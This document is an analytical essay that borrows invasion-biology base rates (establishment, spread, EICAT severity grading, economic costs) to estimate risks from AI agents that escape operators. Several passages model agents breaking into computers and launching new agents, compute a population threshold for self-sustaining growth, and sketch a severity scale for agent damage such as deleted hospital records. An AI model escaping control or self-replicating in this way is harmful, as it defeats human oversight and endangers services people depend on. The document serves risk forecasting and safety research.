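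Unrecorded failures can't explain why so many established species spread, because the spread rate counts only species that established. Suppose that six of the 20 established bird species on the island spread. The spread rate is 30% whether people introduced 40 species or 200, although the share of all introduced species that spread falls from 15% to 3%. So even if missing failures account for the whole gap at establishment, the tens rule's 10% for spread is still too low. Biologists may overestimate spread rates by overlooking small established populations that stay in one valley, but those populations at least persist and can be found later.

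### Which rate to use

The table gives the main rates. "Next stage" means that a study pooled release, establishment and spread.

| Group | Step | What counts as success | Unit | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals, worldwide | Introduction to establishment | Lasting population | Species, averaged across islands and continents | 79% | Jeschke |
| Mammals, worldwide | Establishment to invasion | Invasive, probably meaning widespread | Same | 63% | Jeschke |
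| Birds, worldwide | Introduction to establishment | Lasting population | Same | 50% | Jeschke |
| Birds, worldwide | Establishment to invasion | Invasive, probably meaning widespread | Same | 34% | Jeschke |
| Birds, worldwide | Introduction to establishment | Lasting population | Introduction event | 49% | *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* |
| Fish, mammals and birds, Europe and North America | Establishment, then spread | Lasting population, then spread | Species on the other continent | About 50% each | Jeschke and Strayer |
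| Amphibians, worldwide | Introduction to establishment | Lasting population | Introduction record | 56% (reported mean 67%) | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Reptiles, worldwide | Introduction to establishment | Lasting population | Introduction record | 47% (reported mean 62%) | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Insects | Introduction to establishment | Lasting population | Species | About 10% | National Academies |
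| Vertebrates | Average of steps | Next stage | Species, averaged over tests | 51% | Jeschke and Pyšek |
| Invertebrates | Average of steps | Next stage | Species, averaged over tests | 23% | Jeschke and Pyšek |
| Plants | Average of steps | Next stage | Species, averaged over tests | 24% | Jeschke and Pyšek |
| Plants | Establishment to harm | Negative impacts | Species in a country | 17% | Pfadenhauer and Bradley |
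| Plants | Establishment to harm | Negative impacts | Species on a continent | 25% | Pfadenhauer and Bradley |
| Plants | Introduction to harm | Significant harm | Species, averaged over tests | 6% | Jeschke and Pyšek |

For a mammal or bird already released, the worldwide rates are the natural starting point, and the rates for both steps should come from the same study. For plants and invertebrates, the averages of steps are a fallback when no one has measured the step in question. For an alien plant that has already established, the right harm rate is the one for a country or a continent, depending on the area at stake. That rate is a share of all established species, so a forecaster shouldn't also multiply it by a spread rate. For a plant that has only just got into the wild, the 6% figure covers the whole path to harm.

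An establishment rate from records that lack most failures would be much too high for a developer's log of AI agents, which can include every agent launched, even the great majority that finish a task and stop. For such a log, the vertebrate establishment rates are best treated as upper limits. A rate nearer the 10% for insects is a more sensible first guess, though the evidence for that figure is weak. The spread rates are safer to borrow because they start from populations that had already established.

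## Adjusting for deliberate release and numbers released

People deliberately introduced many of the animals behind the high vertebrate rates, choosing where to release them and often releasing dozens at a time. *Invaders on the Wing* (Clout 2010) reports that more than half of all known bird introductions come from five families, which contain less than 15% of living bird species, because people wanted game birds, parrots and songbirds. If deliberate releases succeed more often than accidental ones, rates based on them are too high for accidental introductions. Companies release AI agents deliberately but don't intend them to keep running without an operator, so it isn't obvious whether deliberate or accidental introductions are the right comparison.

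### Deliberate and accidental arrivals

*Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* (Pyšek, Jarošík and Pergl, 2011) provides the most direct comparison. It sorts 1,007 alien plant species recorded in the Czech Republic by how they arrived. People had sown or planted 93 of them in the wild, for purposes such as landscaping, forestry and bee-keeping, and 45% of these established. The rate was 26% for the 599 species that escaped from cultivation, 17% for the 443 that contaminated goods such as crop seed, and 20% for the 254 stowaways, which travelled with people or vehicles but not in any particular cargo. Species that arrived in several ways are counted in each of those groups.

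Most failed accidental arrivals are missing from these figures. The failures in the Czech data include only plants that somebody saw growing wild but that never formed a lasting population. They exclude seeds that died in the ground, and there may be many of those. Pyšek and colleagues cite a finding that more than 1,400 seeds of 99 kinds of plant reach Antarctica each season in luggage and cargo, and that 30–50% of them get into the environment there. If Czech botanists recorded every failed planting but only one in ten failed contaminants, correcting for the unrecorded failures would cut the contaminants' establishment rate from 17% to 2%. Plants sown in the wild would then be about 22 times as likely to establish as contaminants, instead of 2.6 times.

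Among frogs and toads, too, intentional releases succeeded more often than unintentional ones. Rago, While and Uller (2012), in *Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history*, found this across 408 cases of a species introduced to a particular country or island. They warn that failures are under-recorded, especially for unintentional releases, so the true gap is probably wider.

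Comparing two kinds of deliberate introduction is more useful for AI. *Global analysis of factors affecting the outcome of freshwater fish introductions* (Ruesink, 2005) covers 1,424 cases in which people first moved a fish species from one country to another. The species established in 76% of cases (384 of 506) when people wanted it to live wild, and in 57% (524 of 918) when they only farmed it or used it in some other way. Both groups include failures, although a few fish that escaped from a farm and died could easily go unreported.

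Failures are easier to count in biological control, where researchers release natural enemies of a pest and usually report the releases. Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues (2018), in *Biological control of weeds*, count 1,555 releases of 468 species, mostly insects, up to 2012. They report that 71% of the species established at least once and 63% of the releases succeeded. Insects that attack other insects establish less often. By 2010, 2,007 of 6,158 such introductions (33%) had led to lasting populations. That share matches the National Academies figure but is probably too low, because it counts unknown outcomes as failures.

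Cage birds in Taiwan are a rare case of unplanned introductions with a fairly complete list of candidate species. Liang, Walther and Shieh (2017), in *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds*, started with 283 species that traders had imported. Of these, 95 escaped and 36 bred in the wild, which is 38% of the escaped species and 13% of the imported ones. They counted a species as established if even a single brood left the nest, which is a lenient test.

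| Introduction | Sample | Established | Failures in the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants sown or planted in the wild | 93 species | 45% | Species seen growing wild | Pyšek and colleagues |
| Plants escaped from cultivation | 599 species | 26% | Species seen growing wild | Pyšek and colleagues |
| Plants arriving as contaminants | 443 species | 17% | Species seen growing wild | Pyšek and colleagues |
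| Plants arriving as stowaways | 254 species | 20% | Species seen growing wild | Pyšek and colleagues |
| Fish meant to live wild | 506 first introductions | 76% | Introductions in a fish database | Ruesink |
| Fish farmed or used | 918 first introductions | 57% | Introductions in a fish database | Ruesink |
| Enemies of weeds | 1,555 releases | 63% | Releases that researchers reported | Schwarzländer and colleagues |
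| Escaped cage birds | 95 species | 38% | Escapes that people noticed | Liang and colleagues |
| Imported cage birds | 283 species | 13% | All species known to be imported | Liang and colleagues |

The advantage of deliberate release doesn't last through the whole invasion. Among invasive plants in the Czech Republic, those that arrived by accident occupied as many map squares as those that people had planted. The accidental arrivals that came as contaminants had invaded more kinds of seminatural habitat than the planted species. A forecaster should therefore apply any correction for deliberate release mainly to the establishment rate, and not lower an estimate of how far an established newcomer could spread just because it arrived by accident.

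### Why deliberate releases do better

People who want a species to survive tend to take it somewhere suitable. Rago and colleagues measured how much of each new region had a climate like the species' native range. All of their best statistical models included both climate and intention, so intentional releases did better even after allowing for climate. Ruesink found no effect of the difference in latitude between a fish's old and new countries, but latitude is a crude measure of climate.

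The effect of care after release is harder to isolate. Pyšek and colleagues note that cultivation can greatly improve the chances of even a small population, since gardeners water plants and protect them from frost. Yet the species that people planted in the wild, which probably received less care, did better than the garden escapes. Suitable sites and large plantings may matter more than care. But people planted 42% of the woody species in the wild and only 4% of the others, so some of the gap may be due to differences between woody and non-woody plants.

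People's choice of which species to release can raise or lower the establishment rate. Hunters choose game species, which tended to establish less often in Jeschke and Strayer's 2006 study of 2,362 species of fish, mammals and birds. Of the 20 possible causes of invasion success the study tested, propagule pressure and human affiliation were the strongest across all groups and stages. Human affiliates are domestic animals, pets and species that live alongside people, such as house mice. Their advantage remained when the analysis allowed for the other factors, so it doesn't come only from people releasing them more often. A plausible reason is that animals used to living around people can find familiar habitats, such as barns and kitchens, in most countries.

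Repeated releases raise the chance that a species establishes somewhere, even if no single release becomes more likely to succeed. All 46 freshwater fish species that people had introduced to nine or more countries had established in at least one of them. Repetition alone could explain this, because at Ruesink's overall establishment rate of 64%, nine independent attempts would all fail only about one time in 10,000. Repeated releases in one place may help more, because later arrivals can join the survivors of an earlier release.

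### How much the number released matters

*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) was the first quantitative review of propagule pressure and establishment. It selected 56 studies from about 3,000 papers. These studies reported 96 statistical relationships: 61 for vertebrates, 25 for invertebrates and 10 for plants. The review converted each result to Fisher's z, a correlation coefficient adjusted for averaging. The mean was 0.47 (95% credible interval 0.34 to 0.59), which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44. Larger releases therefore succeed more often, but the number released leaves much of the outcome unexplained.

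Historical records can't fully show that releasing more individuals causes more introductions to succeed. Clout notes that people released common British birds in New Zealand in larger numbers than rarer ones, and common birds may also be hardier. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers set the numbers. Cassey and colleagues could obtain raw outcomes for 11 experiments, which usually recorded whether small captive populations of different starting sizes were still alive after a set time. In these experiments, a tenfold increase in the starting number multiplied the odds of success by 11.1 (95% credible interval 7.0 to 18.5).

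Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If ten founders have a 20% chance of success, their odds are 0.25. The odds for 100 founders would be about 2.8, or a 74% chance, and 1,000 founders would have a 97% chance. Most of the gain came between 10 and 100 individuals. Success was close to its maximum above 100, and usually unlikely but still possible below ten.

The effect was smaller for plants than for animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner. It was also smaller in studies that controlled for other causes of success. Direct counts and proxies, such as how many nursery catalogues listed a plant, gave similar results. The number of individuals and the number of separate releases also had similar effects, although only 14 relationships involved the number of releases.

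Researchers disagree about whether the number released is the main cause of establishment. *Lessons from the establishment of exotic species* (2005), a meta-analysis of birds, found that features of the release, such as the effort put into it, were the most consistent predictors of success. But Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, examined 832 bird records that included numbers and concluded that propagule pressure was not the primary determinant. The two positions are closer than they look, because numbers can have a real effect without being the largest cause, and that effect will be hard to detect in records where most releases were already above 100 birds. For a forecaster, an increase from three founders to 60 is important, but one from 600 to 6,000 probably isn't.

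### The Allee effect

Small populations can die out through bad luck alone, for example if all the chicks in one year are male. Some also face the Allee effect, in which each individual does worse because there are few others around. Crawley and Tanaka illustrate it with a 1932 experiment by the ecologists Allee and Bowen, who found that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone.

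A weak Allee effect slows the growth of a small population, while a strong one makes the population shrink if it is below a threshold size. If 20 moths in a large forest rarely find mates, they may leave fewer than 20 offspring, and the next generation will find mates even less often. In the same forest, 500 moths may find mates often enough for the population to grow.

The results on propagule pressure don't prove that such thresholds are common. Suppose each of ten founders has an independent chance of starting a population, and the group's chance of success is 20%. With 100 founders, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the chance of success rises to 89% without any cooperation. This is higher than the 74% from the average experiment. Clearer evidence of an Allee effect would be one release of 100 animals doing better than ten separate releases of ten.

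### A population threshold for AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka ask whether cooperating AI agents could have a similar threshold. In their model, agents try to create more agents, for example by breaking into computers and starting new agents there. They first consider agents that work alone. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected growth is N(κq − μ) per round of attempts. A population of any size grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it, because doubling the number of agents doubles both gains and losses.

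If all the agents work on one shared attempt, the chance of success can depend on how many there are:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of active agents |
| dN/dt | Rate at which that number changes |
| τ | Average duration of one attempt |
| p(N) | Probability that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds |
| κ | Average number of agents added per existing agent after a success |
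| μ | Share of agents lost during one attempt, through shutdown, detection or lack of funds |

The next step is a formula for p(N). Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra step of depth multiplies the work by a constant factor, and each solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. The chance of failure therefore falls as a power of the work done. If the useful work is proportional to the number of agents, then

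p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents. The exponent β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra agents help: each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Gains and losses balance when p(N) equals μ/κ, which gives the critical population

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. The break-even rate, μ/κ, is 20%, and β is 0.035, so each doubling reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The ratio in the formula is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying that by 16 gives about 463.

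If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a group of 16 agents gains an average of 1.6 per round and loses 3.2, so it shrinks. A group of 1,000 has a success rate of 22%, gains about 221 agents and loses 200, so it grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would have seen the population shrink and might have concluded that the model was safe at any scale.

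The result depends on several assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- A success adds new agents in proportion to the number already active, and computers and stolen credentials don't run short.
- Each agent faces the same risk of loss in a large population as in a small one.
- Extra search keeps solving a constant fraction of the remaining cases, at a cost that rises exponentially with depth.
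- Useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents.
- κ is larger than μ, since otherwise even constant success could not make the population grow.

The assumption about losses is probably the least realistic. Thousands of agents breaking into computers would attract more attention than a dozen, so μ should rise with N, and the threshold could rise or disappear. Crawley and Tanaka mention this possibility but calculate results only for different kinds of teamwork. If agents duplicate some of one another's work, the threshold in one example rises from 463 to about 1,714. If a bottleneck limits the total work, it is about 550. If agents in large groups interfere with one another, the population grows between about 761 and 2,610 agents and shrinks outside that range.

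The threshold is also very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In the example, the lower value gives a threshold of about 1,780 agents and the higher one about 88. Each fit used only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16), and the test didn't involve setting up new agents, so this range is too narrow.

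Another reason not to treat 463 as a point of no return is that the equation describes average growth, while a joint attempt either succeeds or fails for the whole group. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, an attempt at the threshold succeeds one time in five. Four failures would reduce 463 agents to about 190, and one success would then bring them back to only about 340. Rare runs of several successes keep the average steady, so many groups that start slightly above the threshold would still die out.

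Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how success changes. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results for teams on security-related tasks stop at 16. They don't present their toy theory as evidence that current systems are near a threshold. The theory supports their advice even if all its numbers are wrong, because a test on a small group can't rule out a threshold at a larger size.

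### The closest match to a commercial release

A beetle released to eat a weed has to survive without help to do its job, so establishment is necessary for success in that role but not sufficient. Of the 940 established releases whose effect Schwarzländer and colleagues could judge, 54% did at least medium damage to the weed in some places. Released species can also persist outside their intended role. Of the 468 species, 76 (16%) reached other countries on their own or by accident, a figure that counts species whether or not they did any harm there.

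Nurseries sell plants for gardens and gain nothing if those plants also grow in the woods. Similarly, developers choose commercial AI agents for their usefulness to customers, who supply them with computing power and instructions. Millions of paying users show that a model succeeds in its intended role, but they are not evidence of AI establishment, just as a good wheat harvest is not evidence that wheat is invasive.

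Plants and animals sold to be kept are therefore the closest biological group. Garden plants are probably the best match among them, since nurseries sell many nearly identical copies to owners who look after them. The data on cage birds are more useful, because Liang and colleagues included species that never escaped. A forecaster who counts all the model versions in use could start from their 13%, which is close to the rate of about 10% for insects. For versions whose agents have already escaped, the rates of 26% for garden plants and 38% for cage birds are better starting points. These figures already include the effects of care and, for pets, the advantage of human affiliation, so adjusting for either would count it twice.

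If the only available establishment rate comes from species that people wanted to live wild, it should be lowered. The fish that people farmed or used established about 0.75 times as often as those meant for the wild, and the escaped Czech plants about 0.57 times as often as the planted ones. Multiplying the rate by a number between 0.57 and 0.75 is a reasonable correction, and is small compared with the uncertainty about unrecorded failures.

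In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, N includes only agents that take part in adding more agents, so the number of instances that customers run should not be used as the size of a founding population. A company might have a million instances at work and an escaped group of three. Wide use gives agents more opportunities to escape, but it doesn't make each escaped group larger.

Biological control would be the better comparison if somebody deliberately set up AI agents to maintain themselves without an operator. The starting rate would then be 63% per release, or perhaps the 37.5% that practitioners achieved before 1900, when they had little experience.

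## Grading harm and estimating how often it is severe

The harm rates given so far count each species as either harmful or harmless, so a goose that thins out a reed bed may count the same as a snake that wipes out an island's birds. Someone worried about catastrophic AI failures needs to know how often harm is severe, which requires a scale of severity. The main scale for alien species is the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT). Blackburn, Essl and colleagues proposed it in *A Unified Classification of Alien Species* (2014), and IUCN adopted a revised version as its standard in February 2020.

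### How EICAT works

EICAT has five levels of impact, defined by what happens to native species. The examples in the table concern an imaginary alien fish and a native frog.

| Level | Effect on native species | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Concern | Researchers looked for an effect on individuals and found none | Frogs grow and breed equally well with and without the fish |
| Minor | Individuals do worse, but no population shrinks | Frogs are thinner, but there are as many adults as before |
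| Moderate | At least one population shrinks, but none disappears | Half of the adult frogs are gone |
| Major | A species disappears locally but would return if the alien species left | Frogs vanish from one pond, with others living nearby |
| Massive | A species disappears locally or worldwide and would not return unaided | Frogs vanish from an isolated lake |

IUCN calls the top three levels "harmful". The highest level ranges from the loss of one isolated frog population to the extinction of several species worldwide.

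A local extinction is graded Major if it is "naturally reversible" and Massive if it is not. It is reversible if the native species would probably return within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, once the alien species had gone. For example, frogs may return from a neighbouring pond, or people may bring them in by accident, provided that people were already doing so at a similar rate before the local extinction. Reintroduction by a new conservation project doesn't count.

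How easily people could remove the alien species doesn't affect the grade either, because removing rats from an island can't bring back a bird that lived only there and has died out. Removal does often work where native species survive. The Irish Times' *Invasive species cost humans €392bn each year and threaten world’s diversity* (2023) reports that 88% of eradication programmes on islands have succeeded. On Redonda, a small Caribbean island, native plants, birds and reptiles recovered after people removed black rats and feral goats in 2017.

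Under the IUCN (2020) guidelines, assessors first search for every report of a species' effects outside its native range. They assign each report to one of 12 mechanisms: competition, predation, interbreeding, spreading disease, parasitism, poisoning, fouling or other direct physical disturbance, grazing, chemical change to the ecosystem, physical change to it, structural change to it, and indirect effects through other species. Then they choose the severity level that best fits the report and rate their confidence in that choice.

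Assessors grade harm only on observed changes. If an alien fish eats the same insects as a native frog, this isn't evidence of harm, because there may be plenty of insects for both. If frog numbers have halved in five years, assessors can't assume that the frogs will disappear in the next five.

Under EICAT, a species' overall grade is the worst level in any usable report, not the typical level, and one good study is enough. If an alien fish has wiped out frogs in one lake and done nothing in 50 others, its grade is Major or Massive. The grade stays the same even if people later eradicate the fish everywhere. IUCN warns that EICAT is not a risk assessment.

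A high confidence rating means the grade has roughly a 90% chance of being correct, a medium rating means 65–75%, and a low rating means 35%. Confidence is lower if, for example, a drought could have caused the same decline or the study covered too small an area. When the cause of a decline is unclear, assessors attribute it to the alien species as a precaution, which tends to raise grades. But they make no allowance for worse damage that nobody has reported.

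An alien species that lives wild somewhere is classed as Data Deficient if there isn't enough information to grade it. It is graded Minimal Concern only if a study could have detected harm and found none.

### Grading the rose-ringed parakeet

The rose-ringed parakeet, a green parrot from Africa and southern Asia, now lives wild in many European cities. Evans, Kumschick and Blackburn (2016) included it in the first assessment of all alien birds, *Application of the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT)*. The evidence for its harm grade comes mainly from Belgium, where it nests in tree holes that nuthatches, small native songbirds, also use.

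The parakeet competes with nuthatches, and its impact is graded Moderate. Nuthatch populations declined, so the impact is worse than Minor, which would mean only that individual birds did worse. A grade of Major would require evidence that nuthatches had disappeared from an area, and no study showed that. Confidence in the grade is high because several peer-reviewed field studies support the same level.

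The grade applies to the parakeet worldwide, although the evidence for it does not apply everywhere. In 2011, Newson and colleagues found that parakeets had no significant effect on nuthatches in the United Kingdom. Under the worst-case rule, that result can't lower the grade.

Reversibility made no difference to the parakeet's grade, but it determines the mallard's on Lord Howe Island, off Australia. Mallards there interbred with the native Pacific black duck until hybrids had replaced it. The impact is Major if black ducks from elsewhere would resettle the island within the time limit once the mallards and hybrids were gone, and Massive if they wouldn't. The grade therefore depends on a forecast, even though EICAT otherwise excludes forecasts.

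### How many species reach the highest levels

Evans, Kumschick and Blackburn looked for evidence of impacts by all 415 bird species known to have self-sustaining alien populations. They found some for 119. Of these, 82 had impacts no worse than Minor, 28 had Moderate impacts, four had Major impacts and five had Massive impacts. The other 296, or 71% of the total, were Data Deficient.

The severe share depends heavily on what a forecaster does with those 296 species.

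| Treatment of the 296 species without data | Major or Massive | Moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 9 of 119 (7.6%) | 37 of 119 (31%) |
| Count them as harmless | 9 of 415 (2.2%) | 37 of 415 (8.9%) |
| Assume they resemble the rest | About 31 of 415 (7.6%) | About 129 of 415 (31%) |

Leaving out Data Deficient species gives the same percentage as assuming that they resemble the rest, so it isn't a neutral choice. It is common, though. For example, *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity*, a 2025 study, excludes them from its statistics.

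The truth probably lies between 2.2% and 7.6%. Suppose that a is the severe share among studied species, f is the share of species that researchers have studied, and r is how likely an unstudied species is to be severe compared with a studied one. The overall severe share s is then

s = a × [f + r(1 − f)]

About 29% of alien bird species have been studied for impacts, and 7.6% of those cause severe harm. If unstudied species are a quarter as likely to cause severe harm as studied ones, the share for all alien birds would be 3.5%. If they are half as likely, it would be 4.9%.

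There is good reason to think r is below 1, since scientists are more likely to study a bird that wipes out another species than one that lives quietly in a few parks. But some species lack data for reasons unrelated to their effects. Later work on the same birds found that unstudied species tended to have arrived more recently and to occupy smaller alien ranges, so some may be doing serious damage that nobody has noticed, or may do it later. A reasonable guess for birds is 3% to 5%.

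The grades are also uncertain. Of the 146 confidence ratings (some birds had more than one because they had equally bad impacts through two or more mechanisms), 53 were high, 42 medium and 51 low. Under IUCN's rough probabilities for each confidence level, about 65% of the grades would be correct. For impacts graded Moderate or worse, the figure is about 74%, because their evidence was better.

Different assessors can also find different evidence. *How repeatable is the Environmental Impact Classification of Alien Taxa (EICAT)?* (Kumschick, Measey and colleagues, 2017) compared two independent assessments of alien amphibians. Only about a third of the references appeared in both, but the two teams agreed on the worst impact of most species that both had graded. This suggests that the scale is fairly reliable and that much of the uncertainty comes from what people have studied and which studies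 assessors find.

A later assessment of insects found severe harm in a somewhat higher share of species, but its sample was less representative. Clarke and McGeoch (2023), in *Invasive alien insects represent a clear but variable threat to biodiversity*, assessed 352 of 590 species that earlier work had identified as an environmental concern. Sixteen had no alien populations, 211 were Data Deficient, and 125 had evidence of impact, none of them graded Massive.

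The insect study reports 28 records of Major impacts, but a species can have more than one record, so dividing 28 by the 125 species with evidence would overstate the severe share. The discussion lists 16 kinds of insect, including the Argentine ant and the hemlock woolly adelgid, that caused local extinctions or comparably severe damage. Counting all 16 as Major gives 13% of those with evidence, or 5% of the 336 with alien populations. Even 5% is probably too high for alien insects in general, since harmless species were unlikely to make the original list.

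Widespread species tend to have worse grades. Among the insects, each additional country with an established population raised the odds of a worse maximum grade by 3%. Evans, Kumschick and colleagues (2018) found in *Identifying the factors that determine the severity and type of alien bird impacts* that bird species with large alien ranges and varied habitats had the most severe effects. Widespread species may be more damaging, or scientists may study them more. The worst-case rule would also produce this pattern by itself, because EICAT records only a species' worst impact, and a species in more countries has more chances to cause a severe one.

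### Worldwide counts of harmful species

EICAT assessments cover one group at a time. IPBES (2023), an intergovernmental body that reviews evidence on biodiversity for its member states, gives the broadest count. Of more than 37,000 established alien species, it classes more than 3,500 as invasive, meaning they have spread and have documented negative impacts. That is about 9.5%, close to the 10% of the "impact tens rule".

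The agreement only weakly supports the rule, because unstudied species were counted as harmless, as they were in the 8.9% figure for birds. The true worldwide share is therefore probably well above 9.5%.

The share also varies by group. YubaNet's *invasive alien species pose major global threats to nature economies food security* gives the assessment's figures as 6% of alien plants, 22% of invertebrates, 14% of vertebrates and 11% of microbes. Invertebrates may have the highest share partly because people overlook harmless ones. A beetle that kills street trees soon gets onto a national list, while one that lives harmlessly under bark may not.

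The 6% figure for plants is much lower than the 17% to 25% that Pfadenhauer and Bradley found, although both concern harm. This is probably because many official lists label a plant invasive without a study of its effects. If so, the lower figure leaves out undocumented harm, while the higher one may include species only suspected of causing harm.

The IPBES assessment reports that alien species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of plants and animals, and were the only cause in 16%. It also reports that 218 invasive species have caused more than 1,200 local extinctions. Those 218 are about 6% of invasive species and 0.6% of all established alien species. Because the 60% is a share of extinctions, using it as the chance that an established alien species causes an extinction would overestimate that chance by a factor of about 100.

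The 0.6% is the nearest worldwide equivalent of the share of species in EICAT's top two levels. For birds, that share was 2.2% when unstudied species were counted as harmless. The gap is plausible because scientists have studied birds more thoroughly than most plants or insects. Both figures are best treated as lower limits.

*Global Impacts Dataset of Invasive Alien Species (GIDIAS)* (2025) compiles more than 22,000 records of the impacts of about 3,350 species. The records include the EICAT mechanism, the size and direction of each impact, and whether it led to a global extinction. The dataset can be used to compare kinds of harm, but it can't show what share of all alien species do harm because it covers only invasive ones.

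The scale may also change. *Expanding invasive species impact assessments to the ecosystem level with EEICAT* (2026) proposes a version that also grades changes to ecosystems. A measurable change in water chemistry could count as Minor even without a detectable effect on native species, whereas EICAT would count it only if someone showed that it affected them. Adopting the new version would therefore raise the number of species with known impacts even if no species became more damaging.

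### Extinctions caused by introduced predators

Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2004), in *Avian Extinction and Mammalian Introductions on Oceanic Islands*, compared bird losses on 220 islands. A bird species was more likely to have died out on an island where more species of predatory mammal, such as rats and cats, had established after European colonisation. The effect was stronger for birds found nowhere else.

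By contrast, the share of surviving species under threat didn't depend on the number of predators. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues suggest that the most vulnerable birds had already died out. If a flightless bird died out soon after rats arrived in 1850, it can't appear on a list of threatened species today. A low rate of current damage therefore doesn't show that the newcomers are harmless, because they may have already done their damage.

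The comparison can't fully separate the effects of the predators from those of the people who brought them. Islands with five kinds of introduced predator probably also had more ships, farms and hunters than islands with one. But predation by mammals is a well-documented cause of extinction in island birds, so at least part of the relationship is very likely causal. Freitas-Groff uses data of this kind to estimate base rates for AI.

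*Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) linked 30 species of invasive predator worldwide to the extinction of 142 bird, mammal and reptile species, or 58% of all modern extinctions in those groups. The predators threatened another 596 species. Rodents contributed to 75 of the extinctions and cats to 63, with some extinctions counted under both because rodents and cats often reached the same islands.

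A few kinds of animal account for much of the worst damage. But the study's 30 predators are all known to have caused harm, so they don't give a rate of extinctions per introduced predator. The study is more useful for judging how unequal the damage is once it occurs.

### Costs and how they are distributed

EICAT doesn't count economic losses or harm to human health. A mosquito that gives people dengue fever but doesn't affect native wildlife could have a low grade. Cost estimates capture some of this harm. The IPBES assessment puts the worldwide cost of invasive species at more than $423 billion in 2019, and reports that the cost has at least quadrupled every decade since 1970.

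Dividing that total by 3,500 invasive species gives an average of about $120 million each, but this is a poor guide to the typical species, because a few kinds of animal can account for a large share of the cost. *Update on the environmental and economic costs* (Pimentel, Zuniga and Morrison, 2005) estimated that some 50,000 alien species cost the United States about $120 billion a year. Rats accounted for $19 billion and cats for $17 billion, together 30% of the total.

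Costs from alien birds show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Global economic costs of alien birds* puts the recorded total at $3.6 billion and finds that a few widespread species cause most of the costs on mainlands. Most alien bird species have no cost data, so costs look more concentrated than they are. They would still be highly concentrated unless the missing costs are very large.

When costs are this unequal, a small sample usually gives too low an average. Suppose that 98 species cost $1 million each, one costs $100 million and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $12 million, but a random sample of ten species will miss the most expensive one nine times out of ten. Without it, the sample average can't exceed $11 million, and will usually be just $1 million. The same could be true of AI incidents, so a few years of cheap ones would be poor evidence that the average cost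 is low.

The estimates for the most expensive species are also open to dispute. Pimentel and co-authors got their figure for rats by assuming that 1.25 billion rats each destroy $15 worth of goods a year. For cats, they multiplied 568 million dead birds by $30 a bird. Nobody pays that $30, so it isn't a cost in the same sense as a ruined crop. Valuing a bird at $3 instead would cut the national total by about $15 billion.

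Later researchers relied more on published costs. In *High and rising economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*, Diagne, Leroy and colleagues (2021) counted only costs in the InvaCost database that they judged reliable and that people had actually incurred. The total was at least $1.3 trillion from 1970 to 2017, an average of about $27 billion a year. Using a model, they estimated a cost of $163 billion for 2017 alone.

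That is much less than the $423 billion for 2019. If costs quadruple every decade, they rise by about a third in two years, which would bring the 2017 figure to only about $215 billion. The remaining twofold gap must come mostly from differences in data and methods. Diagne and co-authors think their figures are serious underestimates, because many countries and species have no published costs. But recorded costs have risen partly because of more reporting. When a country first pays for a study of an old pest, its recorded costs go up even if the pest does no more damage.

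The finding that a few species account for much of the cost is more reliable for forecasting than any of the totals. It appears in estimates made with different methods, though the exact share of the top few species depends on assumptions such as the monetary value assigned to a sparrow.

### An illustrative severity scale for AI

A similar scale for AI would let a forecaster say which kind of harm a rate refers to. The unofficial, illustrative version below is modelled on EICAT, with organisations and public services in place of native populations.

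| Level | Effect of the AI agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Concern | Investigators looked for damage and found none | An agent enters a hospital's network, and a full check finds nothing changed |
| Minor | Some people's work suffers, but the organisation does its job as well as before | The agent deletes one team's notes |
| Moderate | An organisation or service does its job measurably less well but keeps going | The hospital cancels a tenth of its appointments for a month |
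| Major | An organisation or service stops locally, but would resume within a year through existing arrangements | The hospital closes for two weeks and restores its records from backups |
| Massive | Someone dies, or an organisation or service stops and would not resume in that way | The hospital loses its only copy of its records and closes for good |

"Local" means that a service stops in one organisation or place while others like it keep working. If one hospital closes, patients can go to the next town. If the agents shut down the only payment system in a country, people have no other system to use, so the damage isn't local even if all the computers are in one building. Biologists also have trouble drawing boundaries. IUCN notes that a lake clearly marks the limits of a fish population, but it is much harder to say where one local population ends in a rainforest.

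"Reversible" means that the service would resume once the agents had gone, using staff, backups, insurance and suppliers in place before the incident. These are the equivalent of frogs in the next pond. An emergency government rescue wouldn't count, because it would be like a new conservation project. The one-year limit is arbitrary, but ten years would be too generous, since few people would call a nine-year hospital closure reversible.

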